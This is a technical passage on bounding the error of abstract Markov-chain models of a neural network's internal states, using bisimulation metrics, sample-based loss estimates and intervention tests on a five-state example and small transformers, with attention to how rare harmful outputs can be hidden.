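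Lobel and Parr also prove that their bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions. In their example, one state has a reward of 1, another has a reward of 0, and each always transitions to itself. A faulty model instead moves from the rewarding state to the other with probability εₜ, and the resulting error in value equals the bound exactly. The faulty transition acts like extra discounting because the model never returns to the rewarding state after leaving it.

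The theorem compares two models that have the same states, but it can be applied to groups by using a third model, defined on the network's own states. This model moves between groups with the abstract model's probabilities, and within each group it divides the probability among states in the same proportions as the network does. It has the same values as the abstract model, and its transition gap from the network is at most εₜ.

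### The worst case in the five-state example

K-means with k = 4 returned {A, D}, {B1}, {B2}, {F}. D always moves to F and A never does, so the total variation distance between their transition distributions is 1, the largest possible. The table gives the bounds for this grouping and two others, again with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for F.

| Grouping | εₜ | Derived bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Actual largest error |
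|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, D}, {B1}, {B2}, {F} | 1 | 90 | 9 | 0.90 |
| {A, B1, B2}, {D}, {F} | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.0004 |
| {A}, {B1, B2}, {D}, {F} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the k-means grouping, the derived bound is useless, and the tighter one still permits an error of 9, when the maximum possible is 10. The largest actual error is 0.90, at D, where the true value is 0.907 and the model's value for D's group is 0.009. At A the error is about 0.001. The bounds are larger because they must also hold for a network that is in a state like D at every step, whereas this network is in such a state once in a thousand steps.

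The second grouping's bound of 0.18 is small compared with the largest possible value, 10, but large compared with the expected discounted harm starting from A, which is 0.0085. A model that predicted no harm at all would be wrong by only 0.0085 at A, well within the bound. When harm is rare, the researcher should therefore compare the bound with the expected harm rather than with the largest possible value.

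The transition gap of 0.002 equals the probability that A moves to D, so a model could leave out that move without exceeding the gap. For the derived bound to guarantee A's expected harm to within 10%, the transition gap would have to be about 0.00001, roughly 1/200 of the probability of that move.

### The bisimulation distance as a fixed point

The two gaps describe a finished grouping, but a researcher can compute the bisimulation distance before forming any groups because it compares pairs of states directly.

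The distance d(s, s′) is the difference in reward between the two states plus γ × W(s, s′), where W is the solution of a transport problem. The problem is to turn the next-state probabilities of s into those of s′ by moving probability between states. Moving an amount p from state u to state v adds p × d(u, v) to the total, and W is the smallest possible total. Because d is small between states that behave alike, W is small if s and s′ lead to similar states, even if they never lead to the same ones.

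Because W depends on d, the definition makes d a *fixed point*, a table of distances that stays the same when we recalculate every entry from it. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup prove that this table exists and that repeated updates, starting from zeros, approach it. After the first update, the distances reflect differences in immediate reward. After the second, they also reflect differences one step ahead, and so on. The distances never fall, because increasing d can't decrease W. After n updates, every entry is within γⁿ/(1 − γ) of its final value, so 66 updates are enough for an accuracy of 0.01 when γ = 0.9.

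The distance between two states is never smaller than the difference between their values. For A and D, the values differ by 0.898 and the distance is 0.902. The distance also changes only slightly when the transition probabilities change slightly. This property, which exact bisimulation lacks, matters to a researcher who has only estimates of those probabilities.

With |S| states and |A| actions, each round takes time proportional to |A| × |S|⁴ × log |S|, so doubling the number of states makes each round take more than 16 times as long. Ferns and colleagues also describe a version that ran 100 to 10,000 times faster in their tests. It first finds the exact bisimulation groups, then compares states by the total variation distance over those groups.

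The version that takes less computation treats all states that are not bisimilar as equally different. Suppose the network had two copies of A, one with a 0.002 chance of moving to D and the other with a 0.003 chance. The copies are not bisimilar, so a state that always leads to one and a state that always leads to the other are at a total variation distance of 1, although their bisimulation distance is below 0.001. Ferns and colleagues saw this effect on a five-by-five grid with a high discount factor. As they raised the tolerance, this version went abruptly from grouping nothing to putting all the cells in one group.

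### Grouping states within a given distance

Suppose every member of a group lies within ε of a chosen state, as in the greedy procedure. Two members can then be up to 2ε apart. The bisimulation distance covers both the difference in reward and the difference in what comes next, so a version of the earlier argument gives e ≤ 2ε + γe, and therefore

e ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ).

The 2004 paper multiplies all distances by a constant, usually 1 − γ, to keep them between 0 and 1, so its formula has that constant in the denominator as well.

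For the grouping {A, B1, B2}, {D}, {F} with ε = 0.1, the bound is 2. States in the same group are at most 0.016 apart, and using this figure for ε lowers the bound to 0.32. Ferns and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which replaces 2ε with the average distance from a state to the members of its group. They weight all members equally, but the argument works for any weights. If we weight the members by how often the network visits them, the average is 0.008 and the bound is 0.08, still about 200 times the actual error.

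On the five-by-five grid, the sharper bound was much lower than 2ε/(1 − γ), though still above the actual error. The bound and the actual error had similarly shaped curves as the tolerance changed. This suggests that a bound too loose to be a guarantee could still help researchers choose between groupings, but the evidence comes from very small problems.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) removes the factor of 2 for models that copy each group's behaviour from one representative state instead of averaging over the members. It extends the distance to pairs of states in different processes, so a state in the original can be compared directly with its counterpart in the abstract model. Let σ be the largest distance from any state to its representative, and let e now be the largest distance between a state and its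 counterpart. A representative has the same reward and transitions as its counterpart, so the two can differ only from the next step on, by at most γe. Every state in the group has that same counterpart and is within σ of the representative, so e ≤ σ + γe. This gives e ≤ σ/(1 − γ), half the earlier bound of 2σ/(1 − γ).

Tao and colleagues tested their bounds on random decision processes with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials for each of nine discount factors. Half the states in each process took their behaviour from a representative. The new bounds were clearly tighter than the old ones, but they still grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, which Tao and colleagues call the method's main limitation.

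Using one state to represent a group can hide a rare harm. In the group {A, B1, B2}, a researcher might choose B1 as the representative. B1 always moves to A, which is in the same group, so the abstract model never leaves the group and cannot reach D. The error is only 0.0085, within the bound of 0.16, but the model can no longer produce the harmful output. The averaged model keeps the path to D, with a probability of 0.001 per step.

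The calculations so far assume finitely many states, but a network's internal states are vectors of real numbers. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Trusted Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, prove performance bounds for continuous state spaces. They use a bisimulation distance for a fixed policy and group states that are within ε of each other. To apply these bounds, a researcher still has to obtain the distances.

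### Bounds on the loss from planning

Much of this theory is about planning. It bounds how much reward is lost by finding the best policy in the abstract model and following it in the original process, compared with following the best policy for the original process. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) gives such bounds for four kinds of approximate grouping, two of which are relevant here.

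If the optimal value of every action differs by at most ε within a group, the loss is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

The abstract model's action values are then within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. One action's value may be too high by that much and a better action's too low by the same amount, so each choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Summing the discounted losses over all steps gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

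If instead the rewards, and the probabilities of moving to each group, differ by at most ε, the loss is at most

2ε × [1 + γ(|S| − 1)] / (1 − γ)³

where |S| is the number of original states. This criterion compares the probabilities one at a time, and many small differences can add up to a large one, so the bound grows with |S|.

When γ = 0.9, the bound for similar action values is vacuous once ε reaches 0.05. With the same γ and 1,000 states, the bound for similar rewards and transitions is vacuous once ε reaches about 0.000006. Estimating probabilities that precisely by counting would take far more than a billion observed transitions from each state, so in practice the second bound guarantees nothing.

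Measuring the whole transition gap at once removes the bound's dependence on |S|. Jiang and colleagues bound the loss by 2/(1 − γ)² times the one-step error. If rewards are equal within groups, this bound becomes vacuous once the transition gap reaches about 0.006. Lobel and Parr show that the loss is at most twice the largest error in the value of any single policy. Their own bound on that error raises the threshold to 0.11, so much of the looseness came from the proofs rather than the groupings.

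### From a planner's loss to a network's behaviour

An abstract model can have a small planning loss and still describe the network inaccurately. In the five-state example the inputs arrive at fixed rates, so each state has only one possible action and the loss is zero for every grouping, including the one that hides D. Even with several actions, wrong values often lead to the right choice if the best action is far better than the next best. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* uses this margin, called the action gap, to help explain why some ways of taking a policy back to the original process work much better than others.

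To bound the error for a network, the researcher first has to fix the policy, which here is the rule that supplies the inputs. If a language model reads its own output, the policy also includes the rule for sampling each token. The researcher then bounds the error in the value of that policy, as in the derivation above and in the work of Lobel and Parr. Tao and colleagues also give a fixed-policy version of their distance, with the same bound of σ/(1 − γ). To cover an attacker who can choose any input, the researcher has to treat each input symbol as an action and take the largest gaps across all actions.

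The reward also has to change from what a planner wants to a label that matters to the person judging the network. For example, the reward could be 1 for each harmful output, in which case the result concerns only harm. Grouped states must have the same labels, so εᵣ is 0 and only the transition gap contributes to the error.

An auditor may have no reason to discount later harm. Lobel and Parr's way of counting works without a discount factor if the researcher fixes a number of steps instead. They apply it to the state of the process after n steps, but the same argument covers whole sequences of groups. Over n steps, the network and the abstract model assign any event that can be described in terms of the groups, such as "a harmful output occurs", probabilities that differ by at most

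1 − (1 − εₜ)ⁿ.

For {A, B1, B2}, {D}, {F} and 100 steps, the bound is 0.18. Starting from A, the true probability of at least one harmful output within those steps is 0.095, so again the bound doesn't exclude a model that predicts no harm. A transition gap of 0.0001 would reduce the bound to about 0.01, enough to show that harm is likely to occur in roughly one run in ten.

Both gaps are maxima over every internal state the network can reach, but recorded runs contain only some of those states. The largest gap in the recordings can therefore be smaller than the true one, and a worst-case bound that uses it may be too low. Recorded runs are better suited to estimating average errors, which are less informative about rare states.

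## Measuring the error from recorded runs

Several theorems turn the average error over a network's recorded steps into a guarantee about the abstract model. However, a state that the network visits once in a thousand steps adds only a thousandth of its error to the average.

### Average losses

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, trained neural networks to compress an environment, such as an Atari game, into a simpler one whose states are short vectors. Training reduced two errors, one in predicting the reward and one in predicting the next vector. The paper proves guarantees for two versions of these errors. The global version is the largest error over all states and actions, and the local version is the average over those that occur while a given policy runs. In a large environment, data from many regions are often unavailable, so only the local version can be measured.

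For a Markov chain, let ξ(s) be the long-run share of steps that the network spends in state s, and TV(s) the transition error of s. The average *transition loss* is

L = Σ ξ(s) × TV(s),

where the sum runs over all states. The average reward loss, Lᵣ, is defined in the same way from the gap between a state's reward and its group's. If there are actions, both averages also run over the actions that the policy takes.

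DeepMDP's compressed states are continuous, so its theory has to limit how fast small differences between them grow. It assumes that one step multiplies the distance between two states by less than 1/γ, which is about 1.11 for γ = 0.9. The one-neuron network breaks this assumption because it roughly doubles small differences near 0. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez avoid the problem in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* by using finitely many groups. If two states in a group drift apart until they land in different groups, the drift shows up as transition error.

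### From the average loss to a guarantee

The main guarantee concerns the discounted chance of reaching a labelled state, where a first arrival after t steps is weighted by γᵗ. This guarantee depends on two assumptions.

The first is that the process is ergodic, meaning that the long-run shares settle to the same values wherever it starts. The five-state example is ergodic because every state leads back to A and the trips take either two or three steps, so the chain has no fixed period. A language model's texts end, but a researcher can join them into one long run by adding a reset state between them. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) does this for tasks that run in episodes.

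The second assumption is that φ preserves labels. The three researchers ensure this by reserving part of each group's code for the labels. K-means does not, and with k = 3 it grouped the harmful state F with B2. Running k-means separately on the states with each label would solve this.

The proof follows the worst-case derivation, with averages in place of maxima. Let E be the average gap between the network's discounted chance and the abstract model's. The step after a randomly chosen step is itself a randomly chosen step, so the average gap at the next state is also E. Chances lie between 0 and 1, so the misplaced probability adds at most L on average. This gives E ≤ γE + γL, and therefore

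E ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

For rewards in a range of width 1, the corresponding bound on the average gap in value is (Lᵣ + γKL) / (1 − γ), where K is the largest difference in value between two groups.

A small average gap still allows large gaps on a few steps. If E is at most 0.018, the gap can exceed 0.5 on at most 3.6% of steps, but we can't tell from the theorem which ones.

For particular states, the paper divides the average gap by the state's share, as Rosas does, so the gap at s is at most E/ξ(s). For two states in the same group, the difference between their true chances is at most

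[γL / (1 − γ)] × [1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(s′)].

This bound is weaker for rarer states. If internal states are distributed continuously, any exact vector has a share of zero, so this method gives no bound for it. A researcher can still bound the average gap over a set of states, such as all those that follow a certain kind of prompt, by dividing E by the set's share of steps.

### The average bound in the five-state example

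K-means with k = 4 gives the grouping {A, D}, {B1}, {B2}, {F}. From {A, D}, the abstract model moves to B1 or B2 with probability 0.498 each, and to F or back to {A, D} with probability 0.002 each. A's transition error is 0.002 and D's is 0.998, while the other states have none. So

L = 0.4995 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.998 = 0.002.

A and D contribute about equally, because A's error is 1/500 of D's but A occurs 500 times as often. With γ = 0.9, the average bound is 9 × 0.002 = 0.018. The table gives the actual discounted chances of reaching F.

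| Starting state | Network | Abstract model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0085 | 0.0094 | 0.0009 |
| B1 or B2 | 0.0076 | 0.0084 | 0.0008 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.0094 | 0.89 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.0018, a tenth of the bound, so the abstract model looks excellent by this measure even though it misses almost all of the danger at D.

The bound for the pair A and D is 0.018 × (1/0.4995 + 1/0.001), or about 18. The true difference is 0.89, and the bound is vacuous because no difference can exceed 1. A better estimate of the average gap would not fix this. Even if the researcher knew that the gap was exactly 0.0018, dividing it by D's share, 0.001, would give 1.8. The pair bound would fall below 1 only if L were below about 0.0001.

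The average bound of 0.018 is not vacuous, but a machine that predicts no harm would still satisfy it, with an average gap of only 0.009. The worst-case bounds don't rule out such a machine either.

### Estimating the loss from samples

To measure L directly, a researcher has to know each state's true transition probabilities. A recording contains only one next state for each step, so Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez estimate an upper bound on L instead. If gₜ is the group at step t and the run has T steps, the estimate is

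L̂ = (1/T) × Σ [1 − P̂(gₜ₊₁ | gₜ)].

A step to a group that the abstract model gave a probability of 0.75 adds 0.25 to the sum. The estimate is within ε of the upper bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating the error to within ε = 0.01, with a failure probability of δ = 0.005, takes about 33,400 recorded steps, regardless of the size of the network or the number of groups.

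However, the estimate counts ordinary randomness as error. If a state moves to one of two groups with equal probability, the step adds 0.5 whichever group comes next, even when the abstract model has both probabilities right. The network in the example spends half its steps in A, from which it moves to B1 or B2 with almost equal probability, so the estimate for the k-means grouping is 0.25 instead of 0.002. With 0.25, the average bound is 2.3, which is vacuous.

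The table compares four groupings. The last column counts transitions separately for each input, assuming that A goes to B1 on one input, B2 on another and D on a rare third, and that transitions from the other states don't depend on the input.

| Grouping | True L | Estimate | Estimate with separate counts per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state in its own group | 0 | 0.251 | 0 |
| {A}, {B1, B2}, {D}, {F} | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
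| {A, D}, {B1}, {B2}, {F} | 0.002 | 0.252 | 0.002 |
| {A, B1, B2, D}, {F} | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The plain estimate mostly measures how random the machine's transitions are, so choosing the grouping with the lowest estimate would favour merging states. The estimate is nearly the same for a perfect machine with five groups as for the one that hides D, and the same for the coarsest bisimulation as for a machine that lumps together everything except F.

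Counting separately for each input removes this fault. A network's state and input together determine its next state, so the estimate equals the true loss for this finer model. Gelada and colleagues assumed a deterministic environment for the same reason when they trained on their losses. With a language model's vocabulary, though, most combinations of group and token will be too rare to count reliably.

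A researcher who can run the network can also measure the transition error directly. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* treats the environment as unknown, and notes that estimating the true loss would require drawing many next steps from each recorded state. This is possible with a language model. The researcher can restore a saved state, feed in each likely next token, and weight the group each token leads to by the network's probability for that token. The result is the state's transition error, apart from the contribution of the unlikely tokens left out.

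Three further problems affect the sample size:

- The proof treats successive steps as independent draws, which they are not. If a network stays in one mode for 10,000 steps at a time, a run of 33,400 steps sees only three or four modes. Taking steps from many separate runs is safer.
- The result applies to an abstract model that is fixed in advance. Steps that the researcher used to count its transitions will flatter it, so the test needs fresh runs.
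- An accuracy of 0.01 is too coarse for rare harm. In the example it is five times the loss itself. Measuring a loss of 0.002 to within a tenth would take about 84 million steps by this formula, although a sharper inequality that uses the low variance of small losses would need far fewer.

### Results on five control tasks

The three researchers tested their method on five standard simulated control problems: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), MountainCar, Acrobot, Pendulum and LunarLander. They first trained a policy for each task with ordinary reinforcement learning. They then trained a second network to sort the continuous states into between 512 and 65,536 groups, depending on the task, along with a simplified policy whose only input is the state's group. The guarantee covers this simplified policy rather than the original one.

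The simplified policies eventually matched the originals' rewards. The reward loss was low, but the estimated transition loss for most of the trained models ended between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper states that these values bound the average bisimulation distance and the difference in value. That statement leaves out the factor γ/(1 − γ) that appears in the paper's theorem for labelled states. The factor exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.5.

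The paper doesn't report the discount factor for these experiments, but the bound is vacuous for any plausible choice. It reaches 1, the maximum for a probability, at γ = 0.83 with a loss of 1/5 and at γ = 0.625 with a loss of 3/5. At γ = 0.99, a common choice for such tasks, the bounds are about 20 and 59. Even if the measured loss were zero, the sampling error of 0.01 would be multiplied by 99 and add 0.99 to the bound.

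The researchers warn that the true loss will often be lower than the estimate because of the randomness in the abstract model. But the estimate should be close to the true loss for the standard versions of all these tasks except LunarLander. In those four tasks, the state and the action determine the next state, apart from resets, and the estimate already treats each action separately. The randomness in these tasks comes from the grouping, because where a state lies within its group affects which group comes next, which was Kolen's objection to clustering.

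Some of the error could also come from too little data. The researchers counted transitions over 200,000 steps, but the machine for LunarLander had 65,536 groups and five actions, which makes 327,680 combinations of group and action. Many of these combinations may never occur, but those that occur rarely would have few counts or none.

During training, the network also tended to put nearly all states in one or two groups, a failure known as posterior collapse. A machine with one group predicts its next group perfectly, so a low transition loss is meaningful only if the groups also preserve the labels and rewards. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding penalty terms and training more often on transitions from rarely used groups.

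### Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs

The 2023 paper replaces this training method with one that reduces the average losses directly, using the transport distance from the bisimulation metric. The new method trained up to ten times faster, avoided the collapse, and corrected a fault in how the earlier method learned transitions.

That method wrote each group as a string of bits and predicted every bit independently. The 2023 paper gives an example with four groups, coded 000, 100, 010 and 011. The first group moves to the other three with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Predicting the bits independently gives it a 3/16 chance of staying where it is, which never happens, and a 3/8 chance of moving to a code that belongs to no group. The transition error is 0.56, even though the groups may be perfect. A high loss can therefore come from badly estimated transitions as well as from bad groups. The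 earlier paper avoided this in its measurements by counting transitions instead. The new method predicts each bit from the ones before it.

Delgrange and colleagues report results for γ = 0.99. The table adds the bound on the average gap in the discounted chance of reaching a labelled state, which is 99 times the loss. The failure chance is the abstract model's prediction. The value gap is the difference between the average discounted reward in real runs and the abstract model's prediction of it, both measured from the start of the task.

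| Task | Groups | Transition loss | Bound | Predicted failure chance | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 | 3.7 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 | 2.2 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 | 4.3 |

All five bounds are vacuous. A useful bound at this discount factor requires a loss below about 0.01, and the lowest measured loss is 13 times that. For MountainCar, the abstract model predicts zero probability of failing to reach the goal, but the measured loss is compatible with any probability. The predictions are also discounted, so a failure that is certain to happen 200 steps later would appear as only 0.13.

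According to the paper, small losses guarantee similar behaviour for all states in a group, but this guarantee depends on the inverse frequencies. In Acrobot, the pair bound would exceed two million for two states in a group of average size.

As in the worst case, a fixed number of steps can replace the discount factor. Each step misplaces L of the probability on average, so over n steps from a random starting point, the network's and the abstract model's probabilities for any event described by the groups differ by at most nL. With the losses in the table, nL stays below 1 for up to seven steps in LunarLander, two in CartPole and MountainCar, and one in the other two tasks.

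The value gaps are more encouraging. The largest is 4.3, while values can span a range of 100 because the researchers scaled rewards to a range of width 1. The gaps also shrank during training as the losses fell. But each gap is a single comparison from the start of the task, and the ranking by loss only roughly matches the ranking by gap. Acrobot, for example, has the highest loss but the second-smallest gap. These results support using the abstract models to predict average reward from the usual starting point, but they are not evidence about rare states, and no bound covers those states either.

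### Later work and changing inputs

The same team's *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains a policy on the groups of states from the start instead of simplifying a finished policy. A planner then combines several such policies, each trained for one room of a larger environment. The method gives sample-based guarantees on the value of each policy, and the observed values were close to the predicted ones, though this again compares average performance. The method also suits a designer who can choose the policy better than an auditor who has to explain an existing network.

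An average loss holds only for the states the current policy visits, and a changed policy may visit others where the model is poor. *Deep SPI* (2025) addresses this weakness by limiting how far each update may change the policy. It proves that performance then improves steadily if the reward and transition losses are small. On Atari games, its algorithm matched and often beat both DeepMDP and PPO, a standard learning method.

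A network's users can change its inputs without any such limit. In the five-state example, suppose someone finds an input that sends the network from A to D on one trip in five instead of one in 500. D's share of steps rises from 0.001 to 0.09. If the researcher keeps the abstract model with separate counts for each input, its average loss rises from 0.002 to 0.09 and the average bound from 0.018 to 0.82, even though the network and the grouping haven't changed. Researchers should therefore always describe the inputs behind a measured loss.

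### Why matching frequencies are not evidence

Comparing how often the abstract model and the network visit each group over a long run can miss an error in the model. In the example, the network spends 0.001 of its steps in F. The abstract model spends half its steps in {A, D} and moves from there to F with probability 0.002, so it also spends 0.001 of its steps in F. The two frequencies match exactly even though the abstract model hides the only path to harm.

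The match follows from the way the researcher builds the model. Let N be the number of recorded steps, N(i) the number spent in group i, and N(i, j) the number of moves from i to j. If the model starts with the recorded shares, its share for group j after one step is

Σ [N(i) / N] × [N(i, j) / N(i)] = Σ N(i, j) / N = N(j) / N,

where the sums run over all groups i. Apart from a negligible effect at the two ends of the recording, the shares stay as they were. This holds for any grouping, including one that assigns states to groups at random. The frequencies of pairs of consecutive groups match for the same reason.

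Sequences of three groups are the shortest that can reveal a fault. In the network, every visit to F follows two steps in {A, D}, first at A and then at D. The sequence {A, D}, {A, D}, F therefore occurs about once in 1,000 steps. In the abstract model it occurs about twice in a million steps, because almost every visit to F follows only one step in {A, D}, which the model entered from B1 or B2. A 10,000-step recording of the network would contain about ten of these sequences, whereas the abstract model predicts 0.02.

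## Testing the groups against the network

The way we build the abstract model guarantees that its frequencies match the network's, so the match isn't evidence for a grouping. A useful test is one that a grouping could fail. The table lists six such tests and shows the result of each for the k-means grouping {A, D}, {B1}, {B2}, {F}, which hides the path to harm.

| Test | Result that counts against the groups | Does it expose the merger of A and D? |
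|---|---|---|
| Predict transitions in fresh runs | Predictions are much worse than in the original runs | No |
| Use the previous group as well | Predictions improve | Yes, though the average improvement is tiny |
| Shuffle the group labels | Shuffled labels do about as well | No |
| Repeat with an untrained network | The untrained network does about as well | No |
| Swap states within a group | Outputs change | Only if a swap involves D and the test follows later outputs |
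| Force a group's centre into the network | The wrong centre works as well as the right one | Not reliably |

### Predicting the next group

In the simplest test, the researcher fixes the abstraction map, counts transitions in one set of runs and uses the counts to predict the transitions in another. The usual loss is the average of −log P̂(next group | current group), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A step to which the model gave a probability of 0.75 has a loss of 0.29 nats. If the average loss is much higher on the fresh runs than on the old ones, the model has more groups than the data can support. But a bad grouping that puts A and D together can easily pass this test, because the average of their transitions is the same in both sets of runs.

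A more demanding test also uses the previous group to make the prediction. If the grouping is a bisimulation, the sequence of groups is a Markov chain, so the previous group can't improve a prediction that already uses the current one. If it reliably improves predictions on fresh runs, the grouping is not an exact bisimulation.

In the five-state example, the k-means machine gives F a probability of 0.002 whenever the network is in {A, D}. If the network was also in {A, D} one step earlier, it must now be at D, and F is certain to follow. Using the previous group as well lowers the average loss only from 0.360 to 0.353 nats, because D is rare. But on the steps just before harm, it raises the predicted probability of F from 0.002 to 1. So it helps to list the improvement for each pair of groups as well as the average.

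The test can miss a faulty grouping. For the grouping {A, B1, B2, D}, {F}, knowing the previous group lowers the loss by only about a millionth of a nat. The network is nearly always in the large group, so knowing that it was there one step ago barely helps predict which of that group's states it is in now.

### Controls on a benchmark with known states

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* applied all of these tests to small transformers trained on data from a known machine, a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. The machine had three versions with the same transitions, but they differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the hidden state. In the easy version, three of the four states each produced one symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, no state produced any symbol more than 25% of the time.

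X trained five networks on each version, 15 in total. Each network had two layers, used vectors of 64 numbers, and was trained on 1,200 sequences of 40 symbols. Training continued until the network's loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor's, and all 15 reached that threshold.

X then generated 800 new sequences for the analysis. On 60% of them, X ran k-means with k = 4 on the vectors from one layer and matched each group to a hidden state. X counted the transitions between groups on a separate 20%. The score compares each row p of the true transition table with the estimated row q, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence

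Σ p(j) × log [p(j) / q(j)],

averaged over the four rows. A perfect match scores 0, and a machine that gave every next state a probability of one quarter would score 0.367.

A low score can have causes other than a good grouping, so X ran several controls. One shuffled the group labels, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order. Another used an untrained network with the same design but random weights. A third ran k-means on the last four symbols, without any network.

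| Source of the groups | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, the trained network did far better than the shuffled control but only about 0.006 better than the untrained network, a difference that could easily be chance. The hidden state can nearly be inferred from the symbols, so even random weights that just pass them on produce similar transitions. Beating the shuffled control is therefore not good evidence for the machine on its own. Only the medium version shows an effect of training, with an average improvement of 0.049 over the untrained network. In the hard version, the groups were no better than random labels.

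The control based on the last four symbols did worse than guessing because k-means grouped the symbols badly, not because recent symbols carry too little information. In all three versions, a linear map from those four symbols recovered the ideal observer's beliefs at least as accurately as one from the trained network's vectors. Beating a control this weak is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything.

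In the easy version, knowing the current group lowered the loss in predicting the next one from 1.371 to 1.266 nats, and also knowing the previous group lowered it by a further 0.011. The two gains were 0.032 and 0.005 in the medium version and essentially zero in the hard version. X concludes that a first-order Markov chain is a useful approximation in the easy version and a weaker one in the medium version. That is reasonable for average predictions, but a further gain as small as 0.011 doesn't show that the remaining errors are harmless. In the five-state example, the gain was even smaller, at 0.007, and the merger hid the only path to harm.

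X also tried a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features. Groups based on these features scored 0.117, 0.258 and 0.416, about the same as groups based on the original vectors in the easy version and worse in the other two. The autoencoder was trained for only two passes over about 19,000 vectors, so this is weak evidence against better-trained ones.

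All the divergence scores compare the groups with the machine that generated the data, not with the network. This matters because the network receives only symbols, from which even an ideal observer in the hard version identifies the correct hidden state only 38% of the time. Always guessing the most common state would be right about 37% of the time. The networks in that version predicted symbols almost as well as possible, but the description of them as four-state machines failed. X suggests that their internal states vary smoothly and do not form four separate regions, which would fit the belief-state geometry that other researchers have found in transformers.

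### Swapping internal states

If two internal states are bisimilar, replacing one with the other leaves the probabilities of all later outputs unchanged, provided the later inputs are the same. A *swap test* checks this. The researcher runs the network on one sequence, replaces its internal state with one recorded from another sequence, and measures how much the output changes. If swaps within a group change the output substantially, the members of that group are not equivalent. If swaps between groups change the output no more than swaps within them, which group a state belongs to makes no difference to the output.

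X measured the change in the predicted symbol probabilities, again as a divergence. In the easy version, swaps within a group changed the prediction by 0.009 and swaps between groups by 0.236. The figures were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium version, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard one. In the hard version, swaps between groups had the larger effect in all five networks, but the difference was about a hundredth of that in the easy version.

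These results support the groups as a guide to the current prediction, but probably not to what happens next. X calls the recorded site "resid_post_1", which is the output of the last layer if layers are numbered from zero, as is usual. Later positions in the sequence don't use that vector, so changing it can affect only the prediction made from it. The evidence for the transitions then comes entirely from observation. It is also unsurprising that nearby vectors in the last layer give similar predictions, since little computation remains.

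The five-state example shows why later outputs matter. Swapping A for D does not affect the output until the next step, when the network outputs x. Even a test that follows later outputs may miss this difference if it picks pairs at random, because only about one pair in 250 from the group {A, D} consists of an A and a D. A test of 48 random pairs from that group has about a one in six chance of including such a pair. Choosing members that lie far apart is more likely to reveal a difference.

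In a transformer, swapping a single vector leaves the keys and values stored for earlier positions unchanged. The network may recover the original information from them, so a small change in output doesn't prove that two complete states are equivalent. Testing complete states requires swapping all the stored keys and values.

### Forcing a group's centre into the network

Another test replaces the network's internal state with the centre of a group. If the group represents a hidden state, the network should behave as though it were in that state. X did this at position 12 of each sequence and compared the network's prediction with the true symbol probabilities for the chosen hidden state.

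| Version | No change | Right centre | Wrong centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, only the right centre moved the prediction towards the target. In the hard version, the right and wrong centres helped equally, so the improvement did not depend on which hidden state the group was supposed to represent. The wrong-centre control was needed to show this, because the right centre's improvement alone would have looked like a success.

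Even with the right centre, the divergence never came close to 0, but part of the gap is unavoidable because the target is calculated as if the hidden state were known for certain. Before seeing the current symbol, an ideal observer cannot give any hidden state a probability above 0.70, the largest value in the transition table. In the easy version, when an ideal observer is as sure as possible of the first hidden state, its prediction is still 0.18 from the target.

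A group's centre is an average, so it may be a vector that the network never produces. In the five-state example, the centre of {A, D} is (0, 0.002), and we can't infer what the network would do there from what we know about the five states. Even a small displacement can matter, as it did in the one-neuron network.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common ways of changing activations all moved them away from their natural distribution. Sometimes this shift is harmless because the rest of the network ignores it. In other cases, the changed activations trigger a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The network may then give the expected output for the wrong reason, or change in a way the test doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues point out that whether the shift is harmful depends on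 what the researcher wants to claim.

Swapping in a whole real state avoids the problem of averages, but swapping only some of the neurons can still produce an unnatural state. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Combining one text's vector with another text's stored keys and values may put a transformer in a similarly unnatural state.

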